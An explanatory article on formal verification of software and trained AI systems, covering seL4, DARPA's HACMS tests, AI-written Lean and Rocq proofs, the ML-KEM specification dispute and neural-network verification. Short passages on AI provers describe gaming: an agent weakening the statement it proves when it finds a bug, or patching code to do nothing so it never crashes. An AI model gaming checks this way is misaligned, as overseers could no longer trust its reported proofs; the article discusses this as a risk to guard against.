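# Formal verification of AI systems that have no complete specification

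## What does a formal proof about a program establish?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a written specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The idea dates back at least to the 1960s, when computer scientists such as Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed methods for proving programs correct. Engineers now apply it to railway systems, chip-making machines, cloud services and cryptography.

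A proof needs a specification, but people often want something from trained AI systems that nobody can write out in full, such as a helpful answer or a fair decision. The behaviour of these systems also comes from training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. What researchers can still prove about them, and what assurance is available for the rest, depends on what a proof establishes about an ordinary program, where the method works best.

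### The parts of the claim

Verification starts with someone's informal idea of what a system is for. An engineer turns this idea into a specification in a formal language. The implementation is the code running on a chip in some environment. Mathematical proofs apply to mathematical objects rather than physical chips, so the engineer also needs a model, which is a mathematical description of how the implementation behaves. The proof is a series of logical steps from the model to the conclusion that the specification holds. A checker is a program that accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of the logic.

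A formal proof about a program always establishes that, under assumptions A, a model M satisfies a specification S. In *Formal Methods in Industry*, ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues write the core of this as "M satisfies φ", with the condition that the proof holds at the level of abstraction at which the system is presented. The theorem relates only the model and the specification, which are both mathematical objects, so people have to connect the model to the implementation and the specification to what they want from the program.

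### A sorting program that sorts nothing

A programmer who wants to sort lists of numbers might write the specification "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification on every input, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A checker will rightly accept a proof of this. The programmer can rule out this program by also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every number occurring exactly as often as before. Given 3, 1, 2, the empty list now fails, and only 1, 2, 3 meets both conditions. For plain numbers, the two conditions together determine the output completely.

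That is no longer true when the lists hold records with more than one field. If a shop sorts its customer records by age, two customers aged 40 may come out in either order, so a program proved correct may not keep their original order, even if the user expected it to. Neither condition limits running time, so a program that takes a century to finish can also satisfy both.

The specification gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what people want. Verification checks the model against the specification, while validation checks that the specification matches what people want and that the model matches the world. No proof can complete validation, because what people want is not a mathematical object. Heiser (2026) makes this point about his own project in *seL4*, an article on the verified operating-system kernel of that name. He writes that what people expect of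 a specification is inherently informal, and that engineers can at most get closer to it by proving further properties of the specification. Simpler methods also help, since running the program once on 3, 1, 2 would have shown that it returns an empty list.

Experts also get specifications wrong. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) looks back on nine years of a verified cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. The developers twice found errors in the mathematical specifications they had verified the code against. More often, users found bugs in the small unverified pieces around the verified code.

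The modelling gap is the difference between the mathematical model in the proof and the real system or environment. Suppose the model treats numbers as integers of any size, while the real sorting program stores them in 32 bits. The program decides whether a is smaller than b by checking whether a − b is negative, which works for every pair in the model. But if a is −2,000,000,000 and b is 2,000,000,000, the difference is −4,000,000,000, which does not fit in 32 bits. On typical hardware it wraps round to 294,967,296, and the program treats a as the larger number. The proof is still valid for the model, but it does not establish that the real program sorts correctly.

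A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean anything: the checker, the specification, the model, and the assumptions about hardware. The proof itself is not included, because the checker would reject a bad step. A proof can therefore run to millions of lines that nobody reads. The checker is usually the least worrying part of the trusted base, and seL4's maintainers, in *What the Proofs Assume*, tell doubters to worry about the assumptions first. Checkers do have bugs, though. In August 2026, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof system, published two postmortems on errors in its checker. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced four additional checkers that users can run to recheck a proof.

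### Every input, within limits

A test shows what a program does on one input, while a proof covers all inputs by treating the input as a symbol that could stand for any value. Klein and colleagues (2010) give a one-line example in *seL4*. A program takes two whole numbers and computes x/y if x < y, and y/x otherwise. Testing it with x = 4, y = 2 and then with x = 8, y = 16 runs every line and takes every branch without error. Yet the program divides by zero when x = −1, y = 0 and when x = 0, y = −1. Anyone attempting a proof will discover the problem, because the proof has to show that x < y guarantees y ≠ 0, which is false.

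Trying every input is no way out. Two 32-bit numbers make about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and at a billion tests a second they would take nearly 600 years. (The example has another fault, which its inventors do not mention. Dividing the smallest 32-bit integer by −1 gives a result one too large for 32 bits. A proof about integers of any size would miss it.)

A verification method is sound if M satisfies S whenever the method reports that it does. It is complete if it can establish every true claim of the kind it handles. A tool that rejects every program is sound but useless. Tool builders commonly keep soundness and give up some completeness, so their tools reject some programs that do satisfy S. Completeness means something different for a specification, which is complete if it captures everything people want from the program.

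Many specifications cover only part of a system's behaviour. A safety property, in the formal sense, is a rule that some bad event never happens, such as "the program never writes outside its own memory". Any violation therefore occurs at a definite moment. This is much narrower than what people usually mean by "safe AI". If the danger comes from an attacker, engineers also need a threat model, which states what the attacker can do and what must be protected. A security proof covers all attacks within the threat model, but no others.

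### seL4

The best-known proof about working software concerns seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can do arbitrary damage. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible and runs the rest of the operating system, including device drivers, as ordinary programs that the kernel isolates from one another. When the original proof was finished in 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

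Klein and colleagues wrote the specification in two layers. The abstract layer describes what each kernel operation does but leaves some choices open. For instance, its scheduler may pick any task that is ready to run, or the idle task. Taken alone, this layer would permit a kernel that idles forever, a problem similar to that of the empty list. The executable specification rules this out by making tasks take turns in order of priority. The C code is the lowest layer, below both specifications.

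The theorem establishes refinement, which means that every step a lower layer can take corresponds to a step that the layer above permits. To prove it, the team defined a relation R between low-level and high-level states and showed that whenever R holds before a low-level step, the upper layer can take a step after which R holds again. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code does nothing that the abstract specification forbids. In the model, user programs may change any memory accessible to them in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

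The proof came to 200,000 lines and took 11 person-years, or about 20 including the tools and libraries the team built for it. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two and a half. The step from the executable specification to C uncovered 160 bugs, 16 of which testing and other checks had also caught. The earlier step required some 500 changes to the two specifications, about half of them because of errors in the algorithms or the design, so first drafts of specifications seem to need checking as much as first drafts of code. AI systems have begun to take over this work. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.5 million lines of machine-written proof about the Signal messenger's code, resting on about 26,000 lines that people still have to trust.

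If the assumptions hold, the kernel has no buffer overflows, no null-pointer errors and no calls that run for ever. Later proofs show that the kernel can stop one program from altering or reading another's data, or from interfering with its resources. For some processors, the proofs also cover the binary code, so the C compiler does not have to be trusted. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs, announced in August 2026 that it had finished proving, for 64-bit Arm chips, that the kernel can stop one program from reading another's data. Heiser puts the proofs at well over a million lines in total, all for a single processor core.

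The proofs assume that a few hundred lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, and the handling of caches (fast temporary memory) all work correctly. They also assume that devices that write to memory directly are absent or well behaved. The proof about reading data does not cover timing, so a program could infer a secret from how long an operation takes without contradicting the theorem.

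The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009, but it reports defects in every class of unverified code. One of these, described in the release notes from seL4 (2026), was a critical flaw in all earlier versions for certain 32-bit Arm configurations, including verified ones. A program with enough permissions could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. Klein and colleagues had written that the kernel would never crash, but they had also listed, among their assumptions, that cache operations do no harm if the kernel uses them correctly. The theorem therefore still holds, even though the system could crash. For the next release, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover, and the AI company Anthropic reported a number of the issues they fixed.

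### HACMS

DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested seL4 and related tools against attack in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the threat model. A "red team" of professional penetration testers had no physical access to the programme's vehicles but knew everything about them, including the source code. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

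The red team spent six weeks with the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in every one. They cut a small quadcopter off from its operator mid-flight and took control of it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that they could also have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots, or diverted it anywhere.

Engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, and proved several properties of it. One was a safety property, that the quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or unauthenticated. A quadcopter that dropped every message would satisfy this too, so the engineers also proved a liveness property, which guarantees that something good eventually happens. In this case, the motor controller eventually acts on any well-formed, authenticated message that reaches the quadcopter. Radio jamming violates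 neither property, since a jammed message never arrives. The red team had another six weeks, again with all the code, and failed to break in.

In a harder test, the engineers put seL4 on the mission computer, with the critical code in one partition and an ordinary Linux system running camera software in another. They gave the red team administrator rights inside the Linux partition to simulate a successful break-in. The attackers destroyed the camera application, but in six weeks they could not leave their partition or disturb the flight. In February 2017, Little Bird itself flew with a crew aboard during such an attack, with a virus from a USB stick added to the hostile camera software, and stayed on course.

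The engineers' account in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes theorems about the kernel and the configuration of its partitions, but only an informal link from those theorems to the security of the whole vehicle. DARPA's *HACMS* makes a stronger claim, that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. The failed attacks do support the informal link, but only in the way that tests do. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) also points out that the guarantee about messages dealt only with malformed ones. A well-formed, authenticated order to fly into a hillside would pass.

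### Behaviour that somebody could write down

The mission computer had to satisfy four properties: only authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer, cryptographic keys do not leak, the flight computer receives no additional messages, and the untrusted software cannot influence the flight. All four depend on which parts of the system can communicate with which. Engineers could enforce them through the layout of the system, with one small trusted component for the cryptography, without knowing what the camera software was doing. Nobody proved that the camera software recognised anything correctly, and the flight did not depend on its doing so.

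The specification of seL4, a microkernel, was much longer. A compiler is correct if the machine code behaves as the source program does, but Fisher and colleagues remark that nobody can state concisely what it means for a microkernel to be correct. Still, seL4's designers had decided what each operation should do, so somebody could write it down. They also designed the kernel to make the proof easier. They disabled interrupts during most kernel work and left decisions about allocating memory to user programs, so they had to prove only that the allocation mechanism works, not that any policy is sensible.

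Klein and colleagues did not claim that the kernel was secure for all purposes. They wrote that "secure" would first need a formal definition, and that its meaning depends on the application and on the people who use it. A kernel's designers can leave that question to whoever builds on the kernel, but this is harder for the makers of a general-purpose AI assistant, because the product they sell is the behaviour that nobody has managed to define.

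## What can still be wrong once AI writes the proofs?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and came without a readable paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Nobody could have read that in a day, but the communities behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day.

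They could do this because the statement is short. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex inputs and is closely connected to the distribution of the primes. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib already contained this statement, and experts in number theory and in Lean had vetted it.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement. Dozens of people compiled the files, and several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that, relative to set theory, they cannot accept a false proof. All the checkers worked from an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the source files could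 not have interfered.

Lean also lets users add their own axioms, so anyone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can prove it in one line. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. These checks don't explain the proof, as Torres points out, but they let people know that the theorem is true without trusting Alpöge, Claude or any of the 17 million lines.

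Unlike a theorem about the zeta function, a theorem about software has a modelling gap, because software runs on hardware, and there is no agreement on what the theorem should state.

### The falling cost of proof

The original proof of seL4 took some 20 person-years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to check a theorem that Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Mathematicians had expected this to take years.

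AI agents have also verified an operating-system kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like system, that uses about 1.6 million lines to verify 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, roughly ten times the ratio for seL4, although it also covers the machine instructions. The extra length takes computing time but doesn't give people more to read.

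The work found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also found a bug in the mathematical model of RISC-V, the open processor design that the kernel runs on. That model belongs to the trusted base, so the proof checker could not have caught the error. The xv6 theorems cover only safety properties, so they do not guarantee that every program keeps making progress, or that one program cannot read another's data.

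### Fuzz tests as theorems

Most software has no formal specification, so Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used tests that developers had already written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes programs, running them on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether they crash. For each fuzz test, somebody has written a harness, a short program that passes a string of bytes to some of the library's functions.

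Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how to turn a harness into a theorem. A compiler first turns the library and the harness into a single RISC-V program, adding checks that make any invalid memory access crash the program immediately. A proof that the program never crashes therefore also rules out memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Software then combines the program with mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the entire statement to prove, with no part written by hand. The statement is that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB and every response the modelled operating system might give. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof system comparable to Lean, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.

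Some harnesses test for more than crashes. If a harness compresses the input, decompresses it and stops with an error if the result differs from the original, then the theorem guarantees that decompression restores the original data.

When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. This made the empty-list trick possible, because a program patched to do nothing never crashes. The team therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited every change.

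The proofs cover 239 harnesses and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and a typical proof has about 600,000. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

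The models assume a program with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and no libraries loaded at run time, on hardware that never fails. The theorems do not cover the copies of these libraries on most laptops and phones, which run on other processors from separately compiled code. A theorem about a patched library also does not cover the unpatched version that people have installed. Anthropic released proofs for targets that needed no changes (32 libraries, by Lim and colleagues' count) and specifications for some targets that Claude failed to prove.

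OpenNET also describes a related experiment in which Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the interpreter and CPython, the standard implementation. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases. The proof showed only that the interpreter follows the description, so the evidence that it behaves like real Python came from these tests.

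### Reading once and reading twice

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, object to using a fuzz harness as a specification. Their example is a small library with three functions, which open a data stream, read from it and close it. The harness opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes and closes it. A proof that this sequence never crashes is valid for every input up to 64 MB.

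But the library has a bug. Before reading, it checks the requested length against the length of the whole stream, when it should check against the part that remains. Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first read is fine. The second also passes the check, since 40 is less than 64, but it starts at position 40 and runs to position 80, 16 bytes past the end. Reading in chunks is an ordinary way to use such a library, but the harness never does it, so the theorem does not cover it.

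Lim and colleagues found that, across 29 of the real libraries, the harness called an average of 22.1% of the available functions. It called 58% of them in zlib, a widely used compression library, and 6.5% in cJSON, which reads a common data format. These percentages probably understate how much code the proofs cover, because a single call to a function that parses a file can run much of a library's code. But they do show that the theorems deal with few of the ways a library can be used.

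Calling the functions in random order would not solve this, because a program that reads from a stream after closing it may crash through no fault of the library. Someone has to decide which uses are legal. Lim and colleagues had AI agents extract 234 rules about the order of calls from the code and documentation, and build harnesses that make any legal sequence of calls. The researchers then reviewed the harnesses by hand. The new harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average, and fuzzing with them has already found new bugs.

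These harnesses are still open challenges for AI provers. Because a proof can no longer follow one fixed sequence of calls, it needs an invariant, a fact that holds at the start and that every legal call preserves. In the example, the invariant is that the current position never passes the end of the stream. The faulty check fails to preserve it, so an attempted proof would expose the bug.

### The unverified parts of lean-zip

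In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of zlib in Lean, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts an attempt to break it. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early, and then set Claude to attack the program with fuzzers and other tools. In more than 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two faults elsewhere, and a ZIP file of only 156 bytes is enough to trigger either of them.

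One fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip used this number without checking it against the size of the file. If a tiny file lists a size of several exabytes, lean-zip asks for that much memory and crashes. The agents had proved nothing about this code, though they could have, since the missing requirement is easy to write down: the program must never reserve more memory for the contents than the file could contain.

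The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. Proofs about Lean programs assume this code is correct. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, adding 24 gave 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wrapped round to 23. The runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, and the program read as much data as the file supplied into that space. This is the same kind of overflow that broke the sorting program with 32-bit numbers, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026.

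The blog's author compares this with a 2011 study by Yang and colleagues, who tested C compilers with random programs. They found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a verified compiler, but none in its verified optimisation passes.

### The ML-KEM dispute

The errors in the next case were in the specification and the code was correct, so fuzzing would not have exposed them. ML-KEM is a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. It is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers and is defined in the US government standard FIPS 203. Cryspen, where Bhargavan is chief research scientist, publishes an implementation in its library libcrux and describes it as verified.

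In February 2026 Symbolic Software, a security consultancy, published several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Cryspen replied with Bhargavan's article on the strengths and limits of formal verification, which attributed one fault to a fallback routine for certain processors and another to an unverified wrapper around verified code. The article also stated that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code itself. Symbolic Software immediately followed with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), which listed three errors.

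The clearest example is a rounding error in Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into d bits and later expands them. The standard's formula for expanding a number y is 3329y/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can do this rounding by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and then rounding down. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right amount for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. Someone had probably copied it from the line above. With d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0, but the specification gives 1664/2 = 832. The code itself used the correct formula.

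A second error was in the specification of encryption. ML-KEM does some arithmetic on polynomials in a transformed form, and has to convert the result back before adding it to polynomials in ordinary form. The specification left out one of these conversions, which the code included. The third error was a lemma (an intermediate step in a proof) which stated that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit.

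A genuine attempt to prove that the code matched the specification would have failed, exposing the first two errors. Symbolic Software reports that nobody made such an attempt. By default, Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, and the false lemma was in a file that it skipped because checking was slow. Cryspen's status page still listed these parts as fully verified.

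Symbolic Software overstates its case in places. No sound checker could accept a proof that correct code matches an incorrect formula, yet Symbolic Software argues that completed proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. It also writes that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for each value of d it lists, but for d = 11 they disagree on 640 of the 2,048 inputs. Both sides were irritable. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen had rejected its fixes for the earlier vulnerabilities as "not a good-faith attempt to improve the project's security posture", then adopted them four days later.

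None of the three errors made the code compute a wrong answer, so Cryspen's statement about bugs may well be true of the code that users run. But if Symbolic Software read the build files correctly, Cryspen had not proved that this code follows the standard, and most people would take "verified" to mean that it had.

### Is the specification now the bottleneck?

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, announced that Claude had formalised one of the company's software kits, mostly in Lean. From a couple of short prompts, Claude had produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Some readers concluded that anyone could now verify software with a prompt, while others concluded that nobody knew what such proofs establish.

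In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) partly side with the sceptics, accepting that the bugs were real. But they argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and models and choosing the right assumptions. To verify a queue that several threads share, someone must first decide whether memory can run out, which operations cannot be interrupted, and whether items have to leave in the order they arrived. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this expertise, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Lim and colleagues, who are university researchers, similarly conclude that the difficulty has shifted from constructing proofs to deciding what to prove.

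The model of the system can be wrong, as well as the specification. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model the code that etcd, a distributed database, uses to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned nearly the same model as the one in the original paper on the algorithm that the code implements. This model passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this risk by starting from the compiled program and using one model of the processor for all 239 proofs, so people have to validate that model only once.

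The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that writing a specification is a good way to find bugs. The developers of Monad, a blockchain, began formal verification when they had a written design for a rule about account balances but no code. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that the developers found the first bug in the design within a few weeks, while modelling it in Rocq and trying to prove that accounts could always pay their fees. They later proved that the finished C++ function matches the model. The seL4 team also found many of its design errors this way.

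Tolmach and Klaus agree with this, and call AI with formal methods an excellent way to find bugs. But finding bugs does not show that none remain. A proof attempt exposes a mistake when the code and the specification disagree, as they would have for ML-KEM. If one AI agent writes the code, the model and the specification, the same misunderstanding can enter all three, and the proof will succeed anyway. An agent rewarded for finished proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving when it finds a bug.

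People therefore still have to read the specification, which limits how large it can be. Lim and colleagues left out two of the 32 libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which encrypt much of the internet's traffic. Each has more than 2,000 functions, and a harness covering them all would have been too large for anyone to review properly.

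## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

Programmers wrote the instructions in seL4 and zlib for a purpose. A neural network's code is only a short stretch of arithmetic, and the network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers (sometimes billions of them) produced by training. A proof that the code multiplies and adds correctly would not show that the network recognises a stop sign. A proof about a learned component (a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training) therefore has to take the parameters into account.

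### Regions, conditions and cases

The problem is usually to prove that the output of a network f meets a given condition for every input x in a region X. For a network that controls a heater, X might be all room temperatures from 5 to 15 °C, and the condition might be that the heater is on. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) explains that tools usually search for a counterexample, an x in X whose output breaks the condition. If none exists, the condition holds for every input in X.

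A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In many networks this function is relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Engineers call such a unit a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit.

If the sign of every ReLU's input were known, the network would reduce to one linear formula, and standard methods could quickly check a linear condition on it. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

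*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The reason is that small networks can encode logic puzzles. Suppose a, b and c can each be true (1) or false (0), and a puzzle requires at least one of them to be true. The unit relu(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if all three are false, and 0 otherwise. A puzzle with a thousand such requirements, some with "not a" (that is, 1 − a) in place of a, becomes a network with a thousand such units. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, the network also adds relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) for every variable x. For x between 0 and 1, this term is zero only at the two ends. The network's output is the sum of all these terms, and it can reach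 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that could always quickly verify "the output is above 0" would therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that their tool could ignore many of the ReLUs and only occasionally had to consider a ReLU's positive and negative input cases separately. The verification problem is also decidable, whereas Rice's theorem rules out a general method for most questions about ordinary programs.

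### Bounds and what they lose

Most tools compute bounds instead of listing cases. Interval propagation starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. These ranges always contain the true values, so the condition is proved if the whole output range satisfies it. The method is fast, but it does not track how the values depend on one another.

The function f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x) equals 0 for every x between −1 and 1. Interval propagation bounds each relu(x) within [0, 1] but doesn't track that the two copies are always equal, so it only bounds f(x) within [−1, 1].

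A linear relaxation keeps x in the formulas. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2 or below the line x/2. So f(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2 and, by the same reasoning, at least −1/2, which is half the error of the interval bounds. The lower line could have had any slope from 0 to 1, but a slope of exactly 0 or 1 would have given bounds no better than the intervals. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, tunes such slopes by gradient ascent, which is related to the method used to train networks.

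If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem. For x ≤ 0, both copies of relu(x) are 0, so f(x) = 0. For x ≥ 0, relu(x) is simply x, so f(x) = x − x = 0. The two cases cover every input and the slack is gone. (Plain intervals would not have benefited from this split, since on [0, 1] they still give [−1, 1].)

This procedure is called branch and bound. In a large network, the tool picks a ReLU whose sign is uncertain, splits on it, recomputes the bounds, and splits again only the cases that remain undecided. In the example, the tool could prove f(x) < 0.6 without splitting, but it needs one split to prove f(x) < 0.1. Tools usually also search for counterexamples, so a run ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

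The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods based on bounds can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice. It also says these mistakes can be avoided in theory, because for any network there is another with nearly the same outputs on which intervals are accurate. In the example, that network would always output 0. But constructing such a network in general probably takes exponential time.

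### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested their tool on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft and an intruder, and it outputs a score for each of five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

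One property is that the network always advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. Another is that it never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course. Engineers could write these down because the inputs are physical quantities, so "far away" and "on a collision course" are inequalities between a few numbers. They also only needed to know the right answer in clear-cut situations. The properties don't specify what the network should advise in difficult ones, where a complete specification would be much harder to write.

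Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to a single network each, which makes 186 cases. In the original experiments, some cases took days and some never finished. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so in about a quarter of the cases the network breaks a rule that engineers had chosen to specify.

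Even a full set of proofs would not show that the aircraft avoid each other, because that also depends on how they move after each advisory. Proving it would require a model of flight as well as the network. Some tools can analyse a network together with a model of its surroundings, and two of the competition's benchmarks build the motion of a controlled system into the network under test.

### The 2026 competition

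In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part. In 2026 eleven teams entered 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 cases, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are its results on some of the benchmarks:

| Task | Parameters | Property | Cases | Proofs | Counterexamples |
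|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Right advisory in clear-cut situations | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | Plans stay close to physical limits | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | Small errors; larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Same label for all nearby images | 200 | 139 | 38 |
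| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to some or all pixels | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label for all nearby images | 200 | 123 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network was not difficult, though only 18 cases tested it and some of them changed a single pixel. Size matters less when the region of inputs is small, because the signs of most ReLUs then stay fixed, however many there are. The vision transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller, but transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) use operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The benchmark's designers had already reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible, and the resulting models classify only about 60% of images correctly.

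A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple shows how much splitting contributes. It looks for counterexamples and computes linear bounds, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Part of the difference may be because it ran without a graphics processor.

The second-place tool was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code. It solved 3,108 cases and gave no incorrect answers. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

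Verification tools are part of the trusted base, and the competition cannot always expose their errors. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The organisers penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack could find one. The scores therefore don't show whether ACT's additional proofs are correct. Tools could address this by outputting certificates, which are evidence that a much simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require certificates eventually.

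### Proofs that use an explanation

None of these tools relies on an understanding of how a network does its job. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether such an understanding would make proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand.

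The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They wanted to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than a statement about one small region. There are only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, so a computer can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy (99.92% on average) and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

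The researchers then worked out how the models do it. A transformer's attention mechanism takes a weighted average of information about its inputs. In these models, the order of the numbers hardly matters, and each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller one, so the largest dominates the average and the model copies it to the output.

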